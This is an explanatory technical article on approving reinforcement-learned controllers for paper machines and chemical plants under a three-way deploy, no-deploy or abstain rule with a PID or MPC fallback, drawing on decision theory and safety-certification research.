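# Deploy, No-Deploy or Abstain: Approving Learned Controllers for Industrial Plants with a PID or MPC Fallback

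## Learned controllers, conventional controllers and the approval decision

A learned controller is a control law, usually trained by reinforcement learning, that turns a plant's measurements into control actions. Before it may run an industrial process, someone must decide whether the evidence of its safety is sufficient. Researchers have proposed statistical procedures for this decision with three possible answers: deploy, no-deploy and abstain. Abstaining means that the evidence supports neither approval nor rejection. Unless the answer is deploy, a conventional fallback controller runs the plant, usually a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller or a model-predictive controller (MPC). Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, still counts these two as the most widely used controllers in industry.

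### A paper machine and its control loops

A paper machine turns a wet mix of fibres into a dry sheet in three stages, described in *Modeling and Control of the Paper Machine Drying Section* (Slätteke, 2006). A stock of about 1% fibre flows onto a moving wire, where water drains away until the web is about 20% solid. Rolls then press it to about 50% solid, and steam-heated cylinders dry it until 5 to 10% moisture remains. The mill has to keep this final moisture and the basis weight, which is the mass of a square metre of paper, close to their targets.

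Moisture matters because mills sell paper by weight. On a machine that makes 1,000 tons a day, an extra tenth of a percentage point of moisture saves 365 tons of raw material a year. The mill therefore wants to leave in as much water as the customer accepts, but it must reject paper outside the limits, so it sets its target below the upper limit. In Slätteke's example, a controller that halves the standard deviation of moisture lets the mill raise its target from 10% to 11% without rejecting more paper.

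A feedback controller measures the output, compares it with a target (the set point), changes an input to reduce the difference, and measures again. On a paper machine, scanning sensors cross the moving sheet in a zigzag and measure its weight, moisture and thickness, as the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Success Stories* (2019) explains. The input is steam for moisture and the flow of stock for basis weight. *Multi-variable papermachine control* (1969) describes an early computer system at International Paper that controlled basis weight by opening and closing the stock valve. This valve is far upstream, and Control Engineering's *Cross-Directional Control Aids Paper Making* points out that the sheet has to travel through the whole machine before the sensor registers any change. During this dead time the controller acts on out-of-date measurements, and if it reacts too strongly it will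 overcorrect.

A PID controller computes its input u from the error e, the set point minus the measurement:

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(t)dt + Kd·de(t)/dt

The three constants are gains, which engineers tune for each loop. The gains on the moisture loop are negative because more steam lowers moisture. The first term reacts to the present error, and on its own it usually leaves some error. Suppose one extra bar of steam pressure lowers moisture by one point, and the controller adds two bars per point of error. If wetter stock raises moisture by 0.9 points, the loop settles 0.3 points too wet, because the controller adds the extra 0.6 bar only while that error remains. The integral term removes this remaining error because it keeps growing as long as any error persists. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing and can damp a response that would otherwise overshoot.

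An MPC works from a model of the process. At each step it searches for the sequence of future inputs that minimises a cost such as

Σ [(ŷₖ − r)² + λ·(uₖ − uₖ₋₁)²], summed over the next N steps,

where ŷₖ is the output that the model predicts for step k, r is the set point and λ sets the price of moving the input. The search must respect limits on both inputs and outputs, for example a maximum steam pressure. The controller applies only the first input of the sequence, takes a new measurement and solves the whole problem again. Sarhadi attributes the success of MPC to this ability to handle several constraints at once. Paper mills use it when they change from one grade of paper to another, and *HOFLON* (2025) reports industrial cases in which such changes took up to 30% less time, although experienced operators still step in during upsets. The price is upkeep of the model. When performance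 decays, identifying the model afresh can take two weeks or more, according to Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*.

### Training a controller by reward

Reinforcement learning replaces much of this design work with trial and error. At each step, the learning program receives the state of the plant, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the control law, called a policy, to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

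Spielberg and colleagues train such a policy to control the moisture of paper. Their simulated machine is a single equation, y(t+1) = 0.6·y(t) + 0.05·a(t), where y is moisture and a is steam flow. The reward is the negative of the absolute error, so the best possible score is zero. The policy receives recent moisture readings, its own recent actions and the current error. It learned basic tracking of the set point in fewer than 100 simulated runs and improved over the next 400. A rollout is one simulated run of the plant under a given controller and scenario.

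Trial and error on a real machine would spoil paper and could damage equipment, so training normally takes place in a simulator. The more ambitious simulators are digital twins, which are models of one particular plant that engineers match to its operating data. In *DEPLOY-RL*, a proposal for certifying learned controllers, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) use a proprietary twin of a papermaking line with 18 sensors and 3 actuators. Each rollout covers eight hours in one-minute steps, 480 in all, and the controller has to keep basis weight within 2% and moisture within 1.5% of target. The researchers checked the twin against production records held back for the purpose, comparing the spread of the signals, their correlation over time and their response to sudden changes of input.

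### Where a learned controller may sit

Plants arrange their controllers in layers. Regulatory loops, mostly PID, form the lowest layer and keep pressures, flows and temperatures at their set points. A supervisory layer above them chooses those set points, often taking costs into account. The paper machine has a simple version of this arrangement, in which the moisture controller changes the set point of the steam-pressure controllers, which move the steam valves. *Dynamic Modeling, Efficiency Analysis, and Hierarchical Control of Industrial Airborne Pulp Dryers* (Campos-Salazar and Gonzalez-Salazar, 2026) adds another level in a simulated pulp dryer, where a program that optimises efficiency sits above the loops for moisture, temperature, pressure and fan speed.

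The safety shutdown system is separate from the process control system. Emerson, a vendor of shutdown systems, describes one with its own sensors, valves and logic, used only for safety. The safety standard IEC 61511 requires this independence. E2G's *Engineering 101* explains that if the two systems share a sensor and it fails, the plant can lose control and protection together. A learned controller is a process controller, so it stays outside the shutdown system, which must work whatever the learned controller does.

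A learned policy can work at several places in the control system. It can take over a regulatory loop and move the valve directly. It can also adjust the gains of a PID controller that still runs the loop, an approach that *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) traces through several studies. Or it can work in the supervisory layer, as in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026), where reinforcement learning finds good operating parameters on a simulated benchmark and a tuned PID controller holds them.

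Where a learned policy sits in the control system affects how much harm a bad one can do. A policy that only sends set points has working loops beneath it, though it can still send them the wrong temperature set point. In *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, Badgwell and Bartusiak think deep reinforcement learning is unlikely to replace PID or MPC. They expect it to be more useful for tuning controllers, advising operators during upsets and managing plant-wide disturbances such as the weather.

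### Why a good simulated reward is not evidence of safety

Because rewards are summed over time, a controller can score well despite a short, severe failure. Suppose the limit on moisture error is 1.5 points and the reward is the negative of the absolute error, summed without discounting over 480 minutes. A controller that is always 0.3 points off scores −144 and never breaks the limit. Another that has no error except for ten minutes at 6 points off scores −60, so training would select it even though an inspector should prefer the first.

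Constraints can be built into the training, but Bloor and colleagues note that the usual method satisfies them only on average, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems. They add that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself provide stability or offset-free tracking, both of which process engineers expect. Sarhadi recommends testing controllers of every kind after design, on criteria that their objective may have left out. One of his tests measures how much extra delay a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. This test would suit a paper machine, which has a long dead time.

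The simulator may also be wrong. In Spielberg and colleagues' one-line model of a paper machine, the coefficient on steam is positive, so more steam makes the sheet wetter. They say they set the physical interpretation aside, which does no harm in a lesson on training controllers. But on a real dryer, a controller trained on this model would add steam when the sheet was already too dry, and nobody could detect this error from its excellent score in simulation.

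Real simulators have smaller errors than this, but small errors can still matter. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learned controller that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. Engineers had calibrated the simulator with data from the network, and in a two-day check its energy totals were within 6% of the measured values. The table compares the learned controller with the factory's ordinary rule-based one.

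| Measure | Simulation, 90 days: rule-based | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Real network, 3 days: rule-based | Real network, 3 days: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward (higher is better) | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, K | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Operating cost, ct/kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Running time of the heat-and-power units per start, h (longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

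The ranking by reward reversed on the real network. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the trial lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different storage temperatures. The learned controller ran stably, but anyone choosing between the two by simulated reward would have picked the one that supplied heat less reliably. The last row shows another problem, which was already visible in simulation. The learned controller had the better reward there, but its heat-and-power units ran for less than a third as long between stops, which means more wear that the weighted sum did not show.

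### Approval before use and switching in operation

Using a trained policy on a plant involves two decisions that are easily confused, approval and switching. Before the controller is used, engineers decide whether to approve it as a whole, based on evidence from many rollouts, and their decision holds for a stated range of operating conditions. Switching happens while the plant runs, when a run-time monitor uses current measurements to select either the learned controller or the fallback.

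The Darmstadt network switches between a learned controller and a rule-based one. In production mode, the temperature in the middle of its buffer storage must stay between 45 and 85 °C. If the temperature leaves that range, the building's automation restores the rule-based controller, and the learned controller resumes once the temperature is back inside. This switching does not involve judging the learned controller, so a very poor policy could run indefinitely, repeatedly entering and leaving fallback.

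Approval cannot replace switching either. If the failure limit is 5%, an approved controller may still fail in one of every twenty scenarios of the kind the approval covers, and a monitor has to catch those failures as they develop. On a process with long dead time, however, a monitor detects failures late. When the sensor at the end of the machine first registers sheet that is too wet, metres of equally wet sheet are already behind it.

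Abstention is possible both at approval and in operation, but its meaning differs. At approval, it means that the tests so far do not show whether the controller is safe enough. In operation, it depends on the state of the plant. A monitor may detect a combination of measurements unlike any in the tests, which leaves no sound basis for trusting the learned action, and temporarily hand control to the fallback. The controller remains approved, though frequent handovers would be a reason to review the approval. Jang and colleagues somewhat mix the two meanings. They state their guarantee for whole policies, but they also write that abstention switches the plant to PID or MPC within one control cycle, which describes the speed of a switch in operation.

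### What the three answers mean for the plant

After a "deploy" decision, the learned controller takes over the loops or set points named in the approval, under the conditions tested. The fallback stays installed and ready, and the monitor and safety shutdown stay in service. If the mill later runs a grade of paper outside those conditions, the approval does not cover it.

After "no-deploy", the fallback runs the plant because the evidence suggests that the learned controller fails too often. More tests of the same controller would probably confirm this. The engineers can abandon it or retrain it, perhaps with a different reward, a better simulator or harder scenarios. Retraining produces a new controller, so the old test results do not carry over.

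After "abstain", as after "no-deploy", the fallback runs the plant, and an operator at the machine would notice no difference. But the learned controller may still be good. A controller that fails in one scenario out of ten has about a 12% chance of completing twenty random rollouts without a failure, so twenty clean rollouts are weak evidence that a controller meets a 5% limit. Engineers therefore need more evidence about the unchanged controller, either from further rollouts or from comparable controllers whose safety is already known, and that evidence may lead to approval or rejection. If they treat abstention as a rejection, they may retrain a controller that needs no repair, while treating it as tentative approval would put an unproven controller in charge of the machine. In the meantime, the mill keeps its old moisture margin and forgoes whatever the new controller would have saved.

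## When declining to decide costs less than deciding

Abstention keeps a possibly good controller off the plant and takes up engineers' time, so it needs a justification, usually a comparison of expected costs. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the learned controller is unsafe, meaning that its failure rate across scenarios exceeds the failure limit. This probability is different from the failure rate itself. With a limit of 5%, a controller that fails in 3% of scenarios is safe, but engineers who have seen only a few rollouts may still be unsure whether its failure rate is within the limit.

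### Two thresholds from three costs

Let F be the cost of a false approval, which puts an unsafe controller in charge of the plant. Let R be the cost of a false rejection, which gives up the savings from a safe one. Let A be the cost of abstaining, mainly further tests and the wait for their results. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

- deploy: p·F
- no-deploy: (1 − p)·R
- abstain: A

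Deploying costs no more than abstaining when p ≤ A/F. No-deploy costs no more than abstaining when p ≥ 1 − A/R. Abstention is the cheapest answer between these two thresholds, and there is a gap between them only if A/F < 1 − A/R, which rearranges to

A < F·R/(F + R).

The right-hand side is the highest expected cost of a forced choice. Without the option to abstain, engineers would switch from deploy to no-deploy at p = R/(F + R), where both answers have the same expected cost, F·R/(F + R). Abstention is therefore worth having only if it costs less than this.

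If F = 100, R = 5 and A = 1, in any unit of money, the engineers should deploy when p ≤ 0.01, answer no-deploy when p ≥ 0.80, and abstain in between. If they could not abstain, they would switch from deploy to no-deploy at p = 5/105, or about 0.048, where either answer has an expected cost of about 4.76.

| p | Cost of deploy | Cost of no-deploy | Cost of abstaining | Cheapest answer | Forced choice |
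|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1 | deploy | deploy |
| 0.03 | 3.00 | 4.85 | 1 | abstain | deploy |
| 0.30 | 30.00 | 3.50 | 1 | abstain | no-deploy |
| 0.90 | 90.00 | 0.50 | 1 | no-deploy | no-deploy |

The thresholds are asymmetric because a false approval costs twenty times as much as a false rejection. A 3% chance that the controller is unsafe is enough to withhold approval, whereas rejection requires an 80% chance. If engineers could not abstain, they would deploy at p = 0.03, and about three in a hundred such approvals would be false.

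### Chow's reject option and Yao's three regions

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule for machines that read printed characters. Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints his two papers on it. The first, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), concerns machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Poor printing and electrical noise can make one numeral look like another, so Chow allowed the machine to reject a character instead of naming it. He assigned a cost to every combination of true character and answer, with a higher cost for misreading than for rejection, and a higher cost for rejection than for a correct reading. The machine chooses the answer with the lowest expected cost. Misreadings can have different costs, since mistaking a four for an asterisk may do less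 harm than mistaking it for a nine. The plant decision is a case of this rule with two classes, safe and unsafe, and misreading costs of 100 and 5.

Chow's second paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), gives all errors the same cost. The machine names the most probable class unless its probability is below 1 − t, where

t = (cost of rejection − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer).

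With two classes, the machine never rejects if t is above one half, because the likelier class always has a probability of at least one half. This is the abstention condition derived above, with F equal to R. But equal error costs would suit a plant badly. If both errors cost 100 and abstaining costs 1, the engineers should answer no-deploy only at p ≥ 0.99, so they would keep paying to test controllers that are almost certainly unsafe.

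Chow also worked out how many rejections it takes to avoid an error. A stricter threshold rejects some characters the machine would have read correctly. At threshold t, each extra rejection removes only t errors on average, so at t = 0.01 the machine rejects a hundred more characters to avoid one misreading. The deploy threshold in the plant example works the same way. Of a hundred controllers with p = 0.01, about 99 are safe, and abstaining on all hundred costs 100 units, the same as the one false approval it prevents. With the same evidence, a lower deploy threshold prevents some false approvals but also holds back safe controllers. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, which focuses on safety-critical uses, still credits Chow's 1970 paper with the cost-based model.

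Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, reached a similar rule from rough set theory, which describes categories when the available information cannot fully separate members from non-members. The theory divides objects into positive, negative and boundary regions. According to *A Theory of Three-way Decisions*, three-way decisions arose from the need to explain these regions. Yao interprets the positive region as acceptance and the negative region as rejection. If engineers grouped earlier controllers by their test records, a group in which almost all the controllers turned out safe would belong in the positive region, and a mixed group would belong in the boundary region.

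In *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, a list that starts in 2009, Yao interprets the boundary region as abstaining or deferring and computes its two thresholds from the costs of the decisions. Yao (2011) finds three-way decisions better than two-way ones only under certain conditions on the costs, in *The superiority of three-way decisions in probabilistic rough set models*. In the plant example, abstaining has to cost less than 4.76.

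### How well engineers can know p

The derivation treats p as known, but engineers have to estimate it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the classes. On the plant, estimation errors near the deploy threshold add more to the expected cost than errors near the reject threshold. If engineers estimate p at 0.01 when it is really 0.03, they deploy at an expected cost of 3 instead of abstaining at a cost of 1. If they estimate it at 0.80 when it is really 0.75, they reject at an expected cost of 1.25, only 0.25 more than abstaining.

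A test result does not determine p by itself. Consider a test that 90% of safe controllers and 5% of unsafe ones pass. If one candidate in ten is unsafe, a controller that passes has

p = (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.006,

and the engineers deploy it. If half the candidates are unsafe, the same pass leaves p at about 0.053, and they abstain. Many certification procedures avoid this dependence by bounding the error level α instead, which is the probability that the procedure makes the error it is designed to control. Such a bound can hold whatever the share of unsafe candidates. But an α of 5% does not mean that an approved controller has at most a 5% chance of being unsafe.

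Engineers could estimate p from the records of earlier controllers, but a small record can mislead them. In an experiment that Agrawala also reprints, Donald Foley (1972) drew ten samples for each of two classes from the same distribution, with 28 features per sample. A straight line through a two-dimensional projection of the data separated the classes perfectly, though any such line would be wrong half the time on new samples. A team with twenty earlier controllers and 28 test measurements on each could likewise find a rule that separates safe from unsafe controllers in its records but does no better than chance on new ones. For the normal distributions he analysed, Foley suggested having more than three samples per class for every feature.

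A classifier's answers need checking even when its rejection rate is known. Chow proved that, if the probabilities are right, the error rate can be calculated from the share of rejections at each threshold, without knowing the true classes. Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell (1972) tested this in simulations where the classifier had to estimate its parameters from samples, and the calculated error rate was far below the actual one. Engineers who use an estimated p should therefore compare it with how earlier controllers performed.

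### Costs when people may be hurt

Liu, Yao and Li call estimating losses a main difficulty in applying the three-way method. Losses are even harder to estimate when an unsafe controller could injure someone. People disagree about how much weight to give an injury, and the company gains from the new controller while the operator is the one who might be hurt.

The thresholds depend only on ratios of costs, which limits how much this disagreement matters. Raising F from 100 to 10,000 lowers the deploy threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 but leaves the no-deploy threshold at 0.80. Two people whose estimates of harm differ by a factor of 100 would therefore both reject a controller at p = 0.9 and abstain at p = 0.03. They would disagree only when p is between 0.0001 and 0.01, but most approvals would fall in that range.

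Engineers who don't state a cost for a false approval still imply one when they decide. If they approve at p = 0.01 when they could have paid 1 for more evidence, they are acting as though a false approval costs no more than 100. If they do not want to put a price on injury, they can set a maximum p for approving any controller that could hurt someone, and use costs only to choose among the answers that this limit allows. With a maximum of 0.001, the engineers in the example would abstain when p is between 0.001 and 0.80. Someone still has to defend the maximum, but the savings from the new controller can no longer justify exceeding it.

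### Abstention that never ends

A more serious weakness is that the cost of abstaining is fixed, even though abstaining only postpones a decision that has its own expected cost. If p is 0.03 and no more evidence will arrive, the engineers incur a cost of 1 by waiting and then face the same choice, in which the better option has an expected cost of 3. Waiting therefore raises their total expected cost from 3 to 4.

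Suppose the engineers first run the test described above, which 90% of safe controllers and 5% of unsafe ones pass, and deploy the controller only if it passes. At p = 0.03, unsafe controllers that pass contribute 0.15 to the expected cost and safe ones that fail contribute 0.49. The total is 0.64, compared with 3 without the test, so the test is worth running if the test and the wait together cost less than about 2.36. The figure of 1 for abstaining is right only if it includes the cost of the test and the wait as well as the expected cost of the later decision.

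Waiting also costs more the longer it lasts. If each week costs 0.1 in lost savings, a wait of 48 weeks costs 4.8, more than a forced choice could cost at any p. A poor fallback raises the cost of both "abstain" and "no-deploy", because it runs the plant after either decision. If its faults cost an extra 2 over the period, abstaining costs 3 and the deploy threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.03. A riskier learned controller can then qualify for deployment only because the fallback is bad. Engineers should first check whether they can repair or retune the fallback, whose reliability needs its own evidence.

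Engineers who abstain therefore need a next step that could change the answer. Chow's rejected characters went to "rescan or manual inspection". For a controller, the next step might be more rollouts in scenarios that the first tests hardly covered, and the engineers should write down beforehand which results would lead to approval or rejection. They should also limit the time, money and number of attempts. If an unsafe controller has a 5% chance of passing a test, ten independent attempts give it a 40% chance of passing at least once. Sequential tests, which account for repeated looks at the evidence, can limit this risk.

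If the evidence is still unclear when the budget runs out and the abstention expires, the safer default is no-deploy. This is not always the cheaper choice. In the example, at p = 0.03, no-deploy costs 4.85 and deploying costs 3. But if abstentions expired into approvals, a development team could get its controller onto the plant by running inconclusive tests until the deadline. Defaulting to no-deploy also protects against an estimate of p that is too low.

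People should be able to override an abstention. Anyone responsible for running the plant should be free to reject the controller or keep the plant on its fallback, but only someone who answers for the plant's safety and does not depend on the project's success should be able to approve the controller early. That person should record what the tests missed or which cost estimate was wrong, because an override without new evidence or a corrected estimate only reflects a different tolerance for false approvals.

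### The case for a yes-or-no rule

Critics of the three-way rule can argue that this administrative work is a reason to drop abstention. With only two answers, a named person has to approve or reject the controller, and everyone knows who decided. "Abstain" lets a nervous manager avoid that decision, perhaps for years. The fallback runs the plant after either "abstain" or "no-deploy", so "abstain" may also look like a softer way of saying "no-deploy".

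A cautious plant could keep a yes-or-no rule but replace the forced-choice threshold of 0.048 with a stricter one, approving at p ≤ 0.01 and rejecting everything else. It would approve the same controllers as the three-way rule does at its first decision, and it would never defer. But at p = 0.03 it would reject a controller that has a 97% chance of being safe, at an expected cost of 4.85, when a useful further test might reduce the cost to 1. Under a yes-or-no rule, a manager who fears blame can also still reject any controller, and a false rejection rarely comes to light because the rejected controller never runs.

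Some two-answer rules leave out rejection instead. The rule in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) either trusts a model's prediction or abstains, and Bai and Jin note that a system that abstains too often is of limited use. Such a rule suits a medical report drafted by a model, because a doctor can write the report instead and nobody needs a further verdict on the draft. But the developers of a withheld controller need to know whether to test it further or retrain it.

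Engineers can abstain and still be accountable if a named person signs the abstention and it specifies a next step and an expiry date. If the default at expiry is no-deploy, the three-way rule becomes the cautious yes-or-no rule plus a limited period for gathering evidence. If no affordable test could change the answer, that period has no value and the engineers should decide immediately.

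## What is being certified and which scenarios are tested

Nobody can judge whether a controller is unsafe until someone has specified the scenarios it must handle and how often it may fail in them. Jang and colleagues put these requirements into a deployment contract, a written specification to which every certificate refers. It has four items:

- the scenario distribution, which sets out the operating conditions and how often each occurs. It draws 70% of scenarios from normal operation and 30% from operation under stress.
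- the failure limit ε, set at 0.05, which is the largest share of those scenarios in which an acceptable controller may fail.
- the error level α, set at 0.10, which bounds the probability of a false approval.
- the fallback controller. In their experiments this is a robust MPC that works to limits 15% tighter than the plant's real ones, which leaves room for errors in its model.

The failure limit ε applies to the runs of one controller, and the error level α applies to decisions about many controllers. The controller must be better to meet a lower ε, while lowering α means that stronger evidence is needed about the same controller.

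The mix of normal and stress scenarios is itself a safety requirement. If 30% of scenarios are stress scenarios, a controller that never fails in normal operation can fail in one stress scenario out of six and still meet the 5% limit (0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05). If only 10% were, it could fail in half of them. A project team could therefore make approval easier by arguing for a smaller share of stress scenarios, so people outside the project should set that share. The mix also has to match the plant. If the mill spent half its time under stress, a controller that fails in one stress scenario out of six would fail in about 8% of runs, and its certificate would be based on a different mix of conditions from the mill's.

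### Stress on a paper machine and a chemical plant

Jang and colleagues write contracts for simulations of the paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 as a test problem for plant-wide control.

| | Paper machine | Tennessee Eastman |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 18 sensors, 3 actuators | 52 measured variables, 12 manipulated variables |
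| Length of a run | 480 steps of one minute (8 hours) | 960 steps of three minutes (48 hours) |
| Stress variables | noise from 0 to 0.15, delay from 0 to 5, drift from 0 to 0.2 | 21 programmed disturbances, noise, valve stiction |

Drift is a slow change, such as when a sensor gradually loses its calibration. Stiction makes a valve stick until the force on it is large enough, then jump, so the controller cannot make small corrections.

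Another team would struggle to reproduce the paper-machine contract from this description. The ranges have no units, although a delay of 5 probably means five one-minute steps. Jang and colleagues do not specify how often each combination of noise, delay and drift occurs within the stress part. Two mills could adopt the 70/30 mix, one with most of its stress scenarios near zero and the other with most near the upper limits. The same controller could then pass at the first mill and fail at the second. None of the three variables represents a sheet break, so a certificate based on them would not cover one.

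### A safety score whose terms offset one another

The four items leave out the definition of a failed run, though the failure limit means nothing without it. Jang and colleagues define failure separately, through a score for each run:

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × relative recovery time).

A run fails if its score is below 0.8. The violation rate is the share of the run in which the plant breaks a safety limit. Tail risk is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk at the 5% level. Relative recovery time is the time the plant needs to return to normal, divided by the length of the run.

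Because the score is a sum, good results on some terms can offset a bad result on another. The table gives three invented runs of the paper machine.

| Run | Violation rate | Tail risk | Relative recovery time | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.820 | pass |
| B | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.785 | fail |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | pass |

In run A, the paper is outside its limits for 96 of the 480 minutes, and the run still passes. Run B is outside the limits for only 24 minutes but fails because its deviations are larger and each lasts longer. Failing run B may be reasonable, but a mill that had to reject a fifth of its paper would be unlikely to consider run A a success. Run C is the extreme case the formula allows.

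Whether such runs can occur depends on the definition of tail risk, and Jang and colleagues do not specify which outcomes they average or on what scale. If tail risk measures the size of the deviations, many small violations leave it low, and run A is realistic. If it counts each minute as 1 when a limit is broken and 0 otherwise, the worst 5% of minutes in run A are all violations, so tail risk is 1. That takes 0.3 off the score, which is enough by itself to fail the run. A contract should specify which definition applies.

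The three weights come from domain knowledge. When Jang and colleagues varied them by 20% in either direction, the rate of false approvals changed by 1.2 percentage points, which suggests that the exact weights matter little. But in any weighted sum with a single pass mark, a low value on one term can offset a high value on another. Plant operators could prevent this by setting a separate maximum for each term.

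### Failing a run for either reason

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, designed for companies that buy a learned policy from a vendor and can test it only by sending it measurements and observing its actions. A run fails if it misses its goal or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget d that the buyer sets. The policy's reliability is the share of runs that do not fail. On the paper machine, the cost could be 1 for every minute outside the limits, with a budget of 24. Run A would then fail with a cost of 96, however quickly the machine recovered.

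The tests of this rule used simulated robots, with 10,000 runs for each policy and a safety budget of 100. One policy for a small car reached its goal in every run but exceeded the budget in 19.5% of them, so a buyer who looked only at the task would have accepted it. Another policy missed its goal in 1.6% of runs and exceeded the budget in 3.0%, for a combined failure rate of 4.6%. That is below the 5% limit, but the upper confidence bound, which allows for sampling error, was 5.1%, so the policy was rejected.

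Counting only safety violations can also mislead. One policy for a four-legged robot exceeded its safety budget in 99.8% of runs without noise. When GS and colleagues added noise to its sensors, it stayed within the budget in all 10,000 runs but missed its goal in 93% of them. The budget in this task limits moving too fast, and with noisy sensors the robot could hardly walk. Similarly, a controller that shut down the paper machine in the first minute would produce no wet paper because the machine would not be running.

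The verdict still depends on the budget. For one policy, GS and colleagues averaged the upper bound on the failure rate over nine levels of deliberately harmful noise. The average was 47.5% with a budget of 25, 19.9% with a budget of 50 and 3.3% with a budget of 100, so the policy met a 5% limit only with a budget of 100. The cost, like a training reward, is summed over the run, so it can hide a brief severe violation unless the buyer gives more weight to such violations.

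Jang and colleagues combine all operating conditions into one failure rate, with weights set by the contract, while GS and colleagues test conditions one by one on a grid. For ordinary noise, the grid has nine combinations, from three levels of sensor noise and three of actuator noise. Other tests delay the actions by up to five steps or change the robot's mass and friction by a quarter. The combinations in which the policy passes form its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the buyer may use it.

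A grid can reveal a weakness that an average hides. One policy failed in 2.9% of runs without noise, in 3.0% with the highest actuator noise, and in 38.9% with a moderate level of sensor noise. Under a contract with 95% noise-free scenarios and 5% with that sensor noise, its failure rate would be

0.95 × 0.029 + 0.05 × 0.389 ≈ 0.047,

which is within the limit. With 30% noisy scenarios, it would be almost 14%. From the grid, engineers could approve this policy only for plants with clean sensors. From the average, they would not learn that sensor noise was the problem.

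The number of runs a grid needs grows quickly, however. Nine combinations with 10,000 runs each take 90,000 runs, and three levels of five variables make 243 combinations. A grid also leaves the conditions between its points untested.

### From a failed run to an unsafe controller

In their contract, Jang and colleagues define a controller's failure rate as the share of scenarios in which its run scores below 0.8, and they classify the controller as unsafe if that rate is above 5%. Even a safe controller's passing runs may resemble run A.

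Nobody knows the exact failure rate, so the researchers estimate it from a sample of contract scenarios. With 500 scenarios, they label a controller "safe" if it fails at most 25 times and "unsafe" otherwise. A controller with a true failure rate of 6% has about a one-in-five chance of being wrongly labelled "safe". Jang and colleagues consider such errors small compared with α when the sample has at least 500 scenarios. That is reasonable if few controllers have failure rates close to 5%, but the errors matter more if many do.

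Jang and colleagues also state the guarantee itself in two forms that are not equivalent. In their definition of the contract, it reads

P(deploy, and a run in a random contract scenario fails) ≤ α.

In the proposition that they prove, it reads

P(deploy, and the controller has the label "unsafe") ≤ α.

Suppose a procedure approves every candidate, and every candidate fails in 8% of its runs. The procedure satisfies the first form, since 8% is below 10%. But every candidate is unsafe, so the probability in the second form is 100%. Now suppose 9% of candidates fail in every run, the rest fail in 5% of runs, and the procedure again approves them all. It satisfies the second form, since only 9% of candidates are unsafe. But the probability in the first form is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.05, or about 13.6%, which is above the 10% limit.

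If the labels are correct, the second form implies a weaker version of the first. When an approved controller fails in a random run, either it is unsafe, which has a probability of at most α, or it is safe but fails in that run, which has a probability of at most ε. With the default values, these limits add up to 15%. Engineers should therefore read the certificate in its second form, as a limit on approving unsafe controllers, and not as a guarantee that at most 10% of runs will fail.

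### Searching for the edge of safe operation

Testing a good controller on random scenarios gives little information about where it begins to fail. If its failure rate is 2%, 152 random runs will contain about three failures. Jang and colleagues instead choose each scenario based on earlier results and look for the failure boundary, where the score is exactly 0.8.

Jang and colleagues predict the scores of unsimulated scenarios with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every scenario x a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures the prediction's uncertainty. The model assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. The prediction stays close to the known result near a simulated scenario, where σ is small, and σ grows with distance from the simulated scenarios. With the paper's initial settings, and each stress variable rescaled to run from 0 to 1,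 the correlation between two scenarios' scores is about 0.52 at a distance of 0.3 and only 0.03 at a distance of 0.9.

The assumption of similarity can fail. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) limits Gaussian processes for this kind of search to quantities that are at least continuous. On a paper machine, slightly more noise might break the sheet, and the score would drop suddenly. The Tennessee Eastman disturbances raise another difficulty because their numbers are only labels. Disturbance 4 does not physically lie between disturbances 3 and 5, and Jang and colleagues do not explain how their model measures the similarity between disturbances.

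The search begins with 50 runs. The program then fits the Gaussian process, simulates the scenario with the highest value of a formula called the acquisition function, adds the result and repeats. The formula is

a(x) = −|μ(x) − 0.8| + β·σ(x) + γ·w(x).

The first term is highest for scenarios whose predicted score is close to the pass mark. The second favours scenarios with uncertain predictions, with β set to 2. The third favours common scenarios. In it, w(x) is the contract's probability density at x divided by the density if all scenarios were equally likely, and the researchers cap it at 5. They also rescale the first two terms, dividing the distance from the pass mark by the range of scores and σ by the model's overall standard deviation.

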